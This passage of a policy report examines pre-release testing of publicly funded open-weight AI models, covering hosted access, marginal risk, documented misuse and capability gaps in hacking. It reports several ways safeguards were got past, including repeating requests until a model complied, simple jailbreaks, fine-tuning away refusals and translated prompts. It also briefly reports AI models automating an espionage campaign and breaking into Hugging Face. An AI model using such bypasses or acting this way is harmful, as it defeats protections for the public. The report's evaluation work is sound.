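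These figures describe testing practice and don't show that 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak to help anyone do serious harm, and a developer that tested privately and published nothing would presumably score badly too. Still, the count makes it hard to argue that a funder could rely on the industry's normal practice. A grant that required all four approaches would go beyond what almost any developer of open-weight models now does.

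### Why a funder may owe more than a private developer

A dangerous model does the same harm whoever paid for it. Supporters of mandatory testing before release therefore need a reason to hold public funders to a stricter standard than the law sets for private companies. They usually argue that a public funder chooses the project, spends other people's money and gives the model official authority.

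A government that funds a model helps create it, whereas one that regulates a company interferes with work the company would have done anyway and has to justify doing so. The funder could have paid for a smaller model, a hosted service or something unrelated to AI, so it is partly responsible for the result, roughly in proportion to how much the project depended on its help. Apertus could not have existed in its present form without the Swiss supercomputer. Arcee AI was already building large models when the US Department of Energy offered data and staff for Genesis-Science-1, so the department's share of the responsibility is smaller.

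Public funding strengthens the case for testing before release. Investors in a private company choose to take a risk and can sell their shares, but taxpayers can't withdraw. Taxpayers would pay for the damage as well as the training if someone used the model to attack a hospital. However, supporters of open release appeal to taxpayers' interests too. Taxpayers are owed a decision based on evidence, whether that is to release the weights or withhold them.

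The strongest of the three reasons may be the official authority of public institutions. When a national laboratory or federal university puts its name on a model, a school or small town may reasonably assume that someone competent has checked it. A warning in the documentation, like the one that came with the first Apertus, helps only those who read it. A funder that puts its name on a model should therefore either make sure the model is tested or say prominently that it hasn't been.

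Strict conditions could backfire if they only delayed publicly funded models while people downloaded less carefully tested ones from elsewhere. Even a short delay can matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. By that measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A funder that spent six months testing a model might find that an equally capable one was already public.

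Basing the release tests on marginal risk can address much of this. If a publicly funded model is clearly weaker than those already available, a fairly short comparison should be enough to approve it. Long tests make sense for models that match or exceed the best open-weight models, or that have unusual knowledge of a dangerous subject. A scientific model trained on a national laboratory's data could have such knowledge even if its general scores were modest.

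### The cost for small laboratories

Testing could be too expensive for the universities and institutes that governments most want to support, partly because of the computing required. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that tampering tests, such as fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, need so much computing that they are particularly hard to run on large numbers of models.

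A laboratory testing a single model has a much smaller problem, because fine-tuning one model is comparatively cheap and the methods already exist. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks in a shared framework that needs little additional code, and uses it to evaluate 21 open-weight models.

Expert labour is harder to share. A computer science department can't easily judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, and the people who can are often in government. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing safety institutes with national security agencies, which could use classified information in the tests without making it public. The Swiss government did something like this when Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus tested Apertus 1.5. But the Apertus team didn't test whether the model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, so access to state experts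 doesn't guarantee that the worst risks are tested.

The testing burden should also depend on the model. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A funder could pay for a basic comparison in every grant and keep a central budget for expert tests of the few models that need them. If it can't afford to test a model properly, it can pay for a smaller one or offer the model through a server.

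### A funder judging its own project

The more worrying objection is that a government eager for a national success will pass its own model regardless of the test results. The officials who decide may also have announced the project, defended its budget and promised a release date. Under Hedlin's plan, declining shares in the companies would remove a financial conflict of interest, but the government would still badly want an American model to qualify after promising tens of billions of dollars to catch up with China.

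Vague criteria for judging a model's risk may give experts flexibility they need, but they also let an institution under pressure reach the conclusion it wants. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test gpt-oss. It found that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as "High" capability, the level that signals serious risk. OpenAI said it used "a holistic process" that considers test results, threats and available safeguards together.

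A funder can protect itself by fixing the thresholds before training starts, when nobody knows how the model will score. Comparing the model with existing ones is not enough, because if every developer may publish something slightly more capable than the last release, the permitted level of danger keeps rising. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's comparison for resting on "a moving target". The agreement should also name some capabilities that would block release even if another public model already nearly had them.

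The funder should also choose testers whose budgets and careers don't depend on the project, and have them report to a different ministry or to parliament. Publishing their main findings before releasing the weights would give outsiders time to object, which they did not have under the Apertus timetable. Details that would help an attacker could stay confidential.

Even so, a contract is weaker than a law because the funder and the developer can usually agree to change it. If both want the release, there may be nobody with the right to stop them. The funder could make a waiver harder by requiring a named minister to publish written reasons for it. A minister determined to release the model could still sign, but would have to defend the decision in public if something went wrong.

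## The case for keeping the most capable weights on public servers

A funder that has promised downloadable weights will find it hard to withhold them if a test goes badly. It could promise access to the model instead. Supporters of this approach would still publish the weights of less capable models, but above some level of capability they would keep the weights on servers that a public body controls and let scientists and citizens use the model there.

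Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early and thorough statement of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, and doubted that the models of the time could cause the most extreme damage. But they expected some later models to be too risky to publish, at least at first. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can fix a bug completely and send out the fix automatically. Faults in an AI model are harder to fix, and an attacker has good reason to refuse the update.

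Seger and colleagues looked for ways to get the benefits of openness without publishing a model's weights. For example, a system that discovers drugs might also design poisons, but the public would still benefit if a trusted operator ran it and patients got the resulting medicines. Seger and colleagues didn't mean restrictions on release to be permanent, since a model may become safe to publish once defences improve.

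### What an outside scientist could do

Hosted access is often enough to measure what a model can do. Research on making models follow people's intentions usually requires fine-tuning, which an operator can also offer on its own servers. A public operator would have less reason than a commercial one to hide details that researchers need for a fair comparison.

Hosted access works worst for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that Tan and colleagues describe, lets scientists experiment remotely on a model's internals, but it runs models whose weights are already public. An operator with secret weights would have to stop users from extracting them, and would probably allow fewer experiments.

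Vetted access gives approved people more access than the public gets. They may receive a copy of the weights, which lets them run any experiment and repeat it years later, but the copy could leak. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and a week later the weights were online for anyone to download. Seger and colleagues suggest marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, which might identify the leaker but wouldn't undo the leak. They also describe a "research API", a connection to the operator's server that gives trusted researchers wider permissions.

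In a staged release, the operator widens access step by step and watches what happens. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, giving research institutions early access to study the model's biases and ways of detecting its text. Seger and colleagues argue that an operator who has to keep adding safeguards between stages shouldn't publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. But a trial that reveals no problems is weaker evidence in favor of publishing, since people on a monitored server can't do everything they could with their own copy.

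### Supporters in 2025 and 2026

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, contains the clearest proposal for a public laboratory. It draws on the work of Seger and colleagues. The proposed European institution would begin by publishing its models. Once they became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and provide access through a service it ran itself.

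*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes dividing users into tiers by purpose (learning, exploration and frontier work), which regulators would run instead of developers. Some people who want AI models to count as digital public goods also favor releasing them in stages. One developer whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed suggested publishing the research papers first, then offering hosted use, and releasing the weights last.

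Support has also come from Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which publishes its weights. It worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on a set of release rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green models, but they should give yellow ones a restricted or staged release, which can mean hosted or vetted access, and suspend the release of red ones. An open-weight model leaves the green zone at a lower level of capability than a hosted one would, because an ability that is tolerable on a monitored server may be intolerable in a download. The limit also depends on how well society can defend itself, and the framework leaves it to an overall judgement instead of a number.

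Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On a test of exploiting such holes, it scored 54.4, against 24.4 for the previous version. Security partners tried it first, and wider hosted access followed. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The episode shows that a commercial developer can tolerate a delay. It is weaker evidence that staged release works, because two weeks is little time to observe misuse and Z.AI released the weights anyway.

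Some public funders have made the opposite choice. The European Union is offering computing time on its supercomputers to a company that will build a model with at least 400 billion parameters. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, open weights are a condition of the award. The funder has therefore decided how the model will be released before anyone can test it.

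### The argument from irreversibility

Publishing weights can't be undone, so a funder that starts with hosted access can still decide later whether to release them. Waiting is useful if testers might discover a danger in the meantime, or if defenders could use the time to prepare, for example by fixing security holes that the model can find. But people also go without the benefits of open weights during those months, and a later release doesn't make up for that. Irreversibility is a reason to compare this loss with the harm that waiting might prevent, but it doesn't settle which is larger.

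The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit a month and that hosted access provides 60 per cent of this. Delaying publication then forgoes 4 units a month, or 24 over six months. Suppose also that publishing now might lead to 1,000 units of harm, which the six-month delay would prevent. The expected harm prevented is the 1,000 units multiplied by the probability of the harm, excluding any part that other models would cause anyway.

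| Chance of the harm | Share that would happen anyway | Expected saving from delay | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20 | 24 | Publish now |
| 5% | None | 50 | 24 | Delay |
| 5% | 70% | 15 | 24 | Publish now |

If no other model would cause the harm, delay is worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeds 2.4 per cent. If 70 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, the threshold rises to 8 per cent.

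The result also depends on the quality of the hosted service. If the service provided 80 per cent of the benefit instead of 60, six months of delay would lose only 12 units, and delay would be the better choice in the last row too. A funder has little control over the other numbers, but it can reduce the loss from delay by improving the service.

### The numbers nobody knows

A real funder would have to guess almost every input. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, so there is little evidence even for the benefit of 10 units a month. The 60 per cent is an average over very different users. Someone who only tests a model's answers may lose almost none of the benefit, while an interpretability researcher or a foreign company that can't send its data abroad may lose nearly all of it.

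The probability is even harder to estimate. In the example, the decision changes between 2 and 5 per cent, and no current test could reliably tell those two apart. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Estimating the size of the harm also requires a moral judgement about how many months of research are worth a human life.

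The share of harm that would happen even if a model's weights were withheld depends on what else people can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss before the release in August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how needed for biological threats, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore probably have prevented little harm of that kind. But similar test scores aren't enough to put the share at a specific figure, such as 70 per cent, and the share can change whenever another developer publishes a model.

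Even the saving depends on the six-month delay preventing the harm. If nobody learns or repairs anything in those six months, the harm may happen anyway, six months later.

### Running costs and surveillance

A funder that keeps weights on a public server has to pay to run them for as long as people depend on the service, whereas users and commercial hosts pay to run published weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that a single copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. A popular service would need many copies. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that offers free use of public models, relies on donated computing power.

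Supporters can reply that a laboratory without $200,000 to buy a machine gains little from free weights, and that sharing one machine wastes less than buying several. The running costs also look modest beside the cost of building a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* estimates that a European public laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years, including €1.5 billion for energy and €4.5 billion for staff. Most of the rest would buy chips and buildings that the laboratory needs for training anyway. But that budget is for a research centre, and a free service for millions of citizens would cost more to run.

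Privacy is a more awkward problem, because one of the main reasons for hosting the model is to be able to monitor its users. Solaiman and colleagues note that monitoring raises fears of surveillance, especially when people enter sensitive data. On a public server, the state could see what journalists and political opponents ask. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) similarly favours local hosting partly because no company receives the data.

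A funder could protect users' privacy by giving the server to an independent operator that deletes the logs after a short time and shows them to no one else without a court order. But the sooner the operator deletes the logs, the less likely it is to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over many months. The better reply to the privacy objection is that only the most capable models would be on the server, so the Canton of Ticino could go on translating its confidential documents with a local copy of Apertus.

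### Control over who gets in

Someone has to decide which scientists may use a restricted model, and how. Seger and colleagues worry that developers will favour applicants who suit their commercial interests. They also warn of "independence by permissions", in which academics seem free to choose their research but can study only what the developer allows. They suggest that a separate body, with members from several groups, decide on access. That would reduce the commercial bias, but officials may have favourites too and may not welcome research that embarrasses the government.

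Existing schemes suggest that ordinary bureaucracy could be just as big an obstacle. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing time. Half excluded some types of institution, six didn't specify how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it. Lavinda had also won 25 places for a research team and asked the university's IT department for permission to use them. Eighteen days later, the department had sent only an automatic receipt. This is a single case, and the delay was the university's, but scientists using a public server would need approval from the same offices. A funder could set deadlines for decisions, allow appeals and, as Lavinda recommends, count how many awards are used.

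Other countries would depend on the host government's goodwill for access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that states without their own frontier models must choose between "dependency and weakness". The United States cut off foreign users of two hosted models in June 2026, which makes a promise of access from another government less credible.

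Countries could share control by building the model together. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a board on which each member state has a representative and votes partly reflect how much each has paid. This protects the members, but a country too poor to join would have to rely on older or weaker published models. Supporters of public servers should accept this as a drawback of their policy.

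### Rival weights

A government can keep its own weights on a server, but it can't stop a foreign company from publishing similar ones. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that the risks of open weights will persist if other capable countries don't adopt similar restrictions, and that investment and talent may move to places with looser rules. If a government delayed a release by six months, a comparable open model could easily appear before the delay ended.

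The funder could review its decision every month and publish the weights once a comparable model was available. If that happened after three months in the example, the delay would have caused a loss of 12 units instead of 24, though it would also have had less time to prevent harm. A rival's release shouldn't automatically lead to publication, however, because small increases in risk can add up, as Tse and colleagues warn.

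Delaying the release of weights makes most sense for a model that has no close rival. Genesis-Science-1 could be such a model, at least in its own subject. But the Department of Energy could keep its weights on a public server only if the agreement with Arcee AI allows it.

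## What harm past open releases have caused

The best evidence of how much harm a new release might do comes from models that are already public. It includes documented harm to real people and harmless demonstrations by researchers that a model could do something dangerous. Much of the rest is forecasting. The documented harm is clearest for image models, which people have used to make sexual abuse imagery and deepfakes. There is little public evidence so far that language models have caused serious harm, although tests show that their hacking ability is rising quickly.

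### Sexual abuse imagery and deepfakes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, studied one dark-web forum for a month in 2023. Its report *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* counted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Some showed real children, including known victims of earlier abuse. Covering the report, the Associated Press named Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released in August 2022, as a tool that producers of this material favoured.

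The IWF later found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The totals don't show which model made each video, so they are weaker evidence about open weights than the forum study. They also depend on where analysts look. Bengio and colleagues say that cases of AI-generated abuse imagery, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

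Adults are victims too. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched public model-sharing sites for derivative models that imitate a specific person. They found nearly 35,000, mostly built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open-weight image model. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Many were openly meant for making sexual images. The download count doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because some users will have made harmless pictures and nobody can tell how many images each copy produced.

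For several years, people mostly could not use closed models to make sexualised pictures of real people, because the companies hosting the large image generators filtered sexual requests and could close accounts. Then in the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the closed model on the social network X, made such pictures in huge numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. A careless operator can therefore do as much damage as an open release, and faster. But X was able to restrict the feature within weeks, while nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have downloaded.

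### The public money behind Stable Diffusion

Much of the science behind Stable Diffusion came from a public university, though most people connect the model with Stability AI, a London company. The CompVis group at LMU Munich developed the method with a researcher from the company Runway. Their paper, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges support from the German Research Foundation and from the federal economics ministry, through a project on safe AI for automated driving. Stability AI supplied the computing power for the public model, and CompVis published the first versions of the weights on its own download page.

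Public money helped produce at least one model with a large record of documented misuse. It paid for research that led to Stable Diffusion, while Stability AI, a private company, paid for the expensive training run. That makes the German funders less responsible than CSCS would be for Apertus, and Stability AI might have trained a similar model from the published method without the university's help. Runway made version 1.5 by further training a CompVis version, and later withdrew its copy. Version 1.5 stayed popular for explicit images after developers filtered such images out of the training data for later versions.

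A funder looking only at projects with "language model" or "image generator" in the title would have missed this project. To cover this model, a condition on releasing weights would have had to apply to any model from the funded research, including one trained on a partner's computers. The model's licence forbade using it to harm minors, but that evidently did little to stop people who were already breaking criminal law.

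### Malware and intrusions

LameHug is one of the clearest cases of malware that uses an open-weight language model. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. The program sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model, and received commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. It did not say how many victims there were.

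The LameHug malware used a model hosted by Hugging Face instead of carrying its own copy, so the host could have cut off access even though the weights were public. The commands the model generated were routine enough that the attackers could have written them in advance. Malware can use closed models in the same way. In November 2025, Google described PromptFlux, experimental malware that called Google's closed model, Gemini.

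PromptLock was a demonstration, with no known victims. Researchers at New York University built the ransomware prototype, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, before it was known to be a research prototype.

The most serious intrusions on record involve closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the operations. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also closed. These cases show that hosted access doesn't prevent misuse or accidents. But which cases get recorded also depends on who can detect them.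 Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's servers, whereas the developer of a downloaded model would have seen nothing.

### Versions without safeguards

People openly share models modified to remove their refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 pages offering such models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0 per cent of these requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. More than half of the modified models came in a file format suited to home computers.

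The study measures how many uncensored models are available and how readily they answer. It doesn't show that anyone acted on the answers, and compliance is weak evidence that an answer was correct or hard to find elsewhere. Some people want an uncensored model for fiction or for security work that ordinary models refuse, as Hugging Face's staff found during their own investigation. But the count does establish that a funder can't treat the removal of safeguards as a remote possibility. If a model becomes popular, someone will almost certainly publish a version without them, so most users won't need the skill to make one.

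### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A smaller gap gives defenders less time to prepare for open models that can do what closed ones already can.

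AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the Z.AI model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it is based on fewer simulations.

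The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. In a summary released on 17 July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". It rated the model on par with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability. The strongest closed models were still well ahead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known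 software flaw into a working attack, compared with 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests. It never refused the 10 tasks that involved building an attack but didn't sound malicious. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and left the trained refusals in place, so an attacker could get at least as much help from the model as these results show.

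Other estimates of the gap vary with the date, the skill and the models compared. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on Barry's analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

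| Estimate | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | Leading models of the time | 5–22 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | Leading models of the time | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
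| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall | Best available | 4 months on average |

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much changes in that time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for the earlier model in the same comparison. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

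By December, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra had solved a harder simulated network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger defences and no planted way in, though AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. If the recent lag between closed and open-weight models holds, someone will publish weights in 2027 that can do the same.

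None of these figures measures the gap for publicly funded models such as Apertus, which trail both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

### GLM-5.3 and the forecasts of disaster

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. That prediction has been partly tested since Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. The model put comparable abilities within reach of both groups, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

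Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and gains if customers distrust open models. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular also found serious abilities in GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

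In the most worrying demonstration, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing costs. Nobody suffered harm, and a criminal would still have had to lure people to a malicious page. The experiment shows that a serious capability is cheap and available to anyone, but it didn't measure how often criminals use it.

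The predicted disaster hasn't clearly happened so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing, more than a month after the weights came out, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. October then brought a wave of critical software flaws and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mostly stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it. A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence of harm, since defenders are also using AI to find and fix them.

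Supporters of open models emphasize that defensive use. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems like the one that stopped an attack on his company could fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change tactics in a week. The objection seems right for hospitals and small towns, which often run old software and have few security staff. A company such as Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is much better placed to benefit.

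### Biological weapons

There is no documented case of an open-weight model helping someone carry out a biological attack. The evidence comes from tests, many of which don't measure real assistance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. But the test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would have counted as worrying.

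In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal and colleagues, 2023), participants questioned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its refusals removed. Some obtained nearly all the key information about acquiring a dangerous virus. The experiment had no comparison group working only with a search engine, so it can't show how much the model added. The RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared the plans of teams that had a language model with those of teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference.

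Both experiments used models now far out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss suggests that this release added little to what other open models offered. We have no comparable reassurance about a stronger biology model, and waiting for documented harm would be a terrible way to learn how dangerous it is.

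### Marginal risk in two cases

The release of Stable Diffusion added harm beyond what earlier tools made possible. Fake sexual pictures existed before 2022, but convincing ones took skill or hours of work, and the main hosted generators tried to block them. Stable Diffusion let people make them privately, in any quantity, on a home computer. Later developers and the people who built thousands of derivative models that imitate real women share the blame, but they needed published weights to start from.

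The release of Qwen2.5-Coder made little difference to LameHug. The attackers needed simple commands, which they could have written themselves or obtained from many other models. Without Qwen2.5-Coder, the program would probably have differed by a few lines and the victims would have been no safer. This conclusion does not extend to every use of Qwen.

GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Closed models had similar hacking skills months earlier, but its release made those skills available to people whom Anthropic or OpenAI would have refused. Test scores alone don't show this difference, because CAISI and AISI test closed models with some safeguards switched off. To estimate marginal risk, a funder has to compare the new model with what an attacker can actually use.

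### A baseline that keeps rising

The comparison also fails if every developer treats the previous release as the baseline. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. If ten developers in turn each released a model at that limit, the tenth would be about 2.6 times (1.1 to the power of 10) as dangerous as the original baseline, though no single release would appear to have caused the problem.

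In the summer of 2026, comparing each new model with the one before it would have shown a smaller increase in hacking ability than comparing August's model with June's. Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which its developer could have called a modest step. A month later, Z.AI presented GLM-5.3, which scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on a test of exploiting security holes. Two developers can also excuse each other's releases in advance if each says that the other is about to publish something similar.

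A funder could instead fix the baseline on the day it signs the agreement, and count everything that open models have added since. But a fixed baseline can weigh against a release even when withholding it would protect almost nobody, for example because five equally dangerous models are already public. The funder can use both comparisons, checking the model against today's models to decide whether withholding it would prevent harm, and against the fixed baseline to decide whether the whole sequence of releases has become dangerous. If the sequence has become dangerous, the funder should stop paying for the next step or press other governments to agree on a limit.

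### What a lack of reports can show

Whether anyone reports misuse depends heavily on the type of harm. Abuse images circulate, so analysts can find and count them even when the model ran offline. Text leaves less evidence, so if someone plans an attack with a model on a home computer, investigators may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Booz Allen Hamilton mentions a suspected Chinese operation against several Asian government bodies in August 2026 that reportedly used autonomous AI, but doesn't name the model.

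Even if every harm were reported, a record with no catastrophes would not rule out rare ones. Suppose that 30 similar models had each been public for a year without causing a catastrophe. A statistical rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials to estimate the highest risk still reasonably consistent with seeing no events. Here that is 3 ÷ 30, or about 10 per cent per model per year. If investigators would notice only half of such events, the figure doubles to about 20 per cent. The true risk could be far lower, but this record couldn't prove it. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is least true when a release is much more capable than they were.

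A lack of reports is more informative about common harms. If open language models had made successful attacks on hospitals ten times as frequent, hospitals and insurers would have noticed, whatever model the attackers used. Several years of wide use without such an increase is good evidence against the more extreme early predictions about older models. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which had been public for only about three months by the start of December 2026, because an intrusion can go undetected for longer than that.

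None of the cases described here involved Apertus, OLMo or EuroVLM. This is only mildly reassuring, because these models are weaker and mostly less popular than companies' leading models, so criminals have had little reason to choose them.

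## What tests before release can and cannot show

A new model has no record of misuse, so a funder deciding whether to publish it has to rely on tests. Sending harmful requests to an open-weight model exactly as the developer plans to ship it can give badly misleading results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss long written questions about creating biological threats. The release version scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the team had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

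Few users could do that training themselves, but they don't need to, because thousands of uncensored models are already online. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. Anyone can use what the most capable group republishes, so a funder has to know what that group could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without them grows with the model's size.

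### A release evaluation in order

Preparation for testing starts before training, when the developer records the data's sources and languages and what it filtered out. Testers use this record to decide what to look for. A model trained on a laboratory's pathogen records needs different tests from one trained on court judgments. But the record can't replace the tests, because researchers don't yet know how to predict a model's abilities from its training text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents.

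Testers measure what a base model knows and can do before the developer trains it to refuse anything. They have to choose the questions carefully. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a standard four-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

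Testers then examine the finished model with its safeguards on. This shows what most people will encounter, including those who run into harm by accident. The tests should cover every major language the model supports, since a translated request sometimes gets past refusals that work in English.

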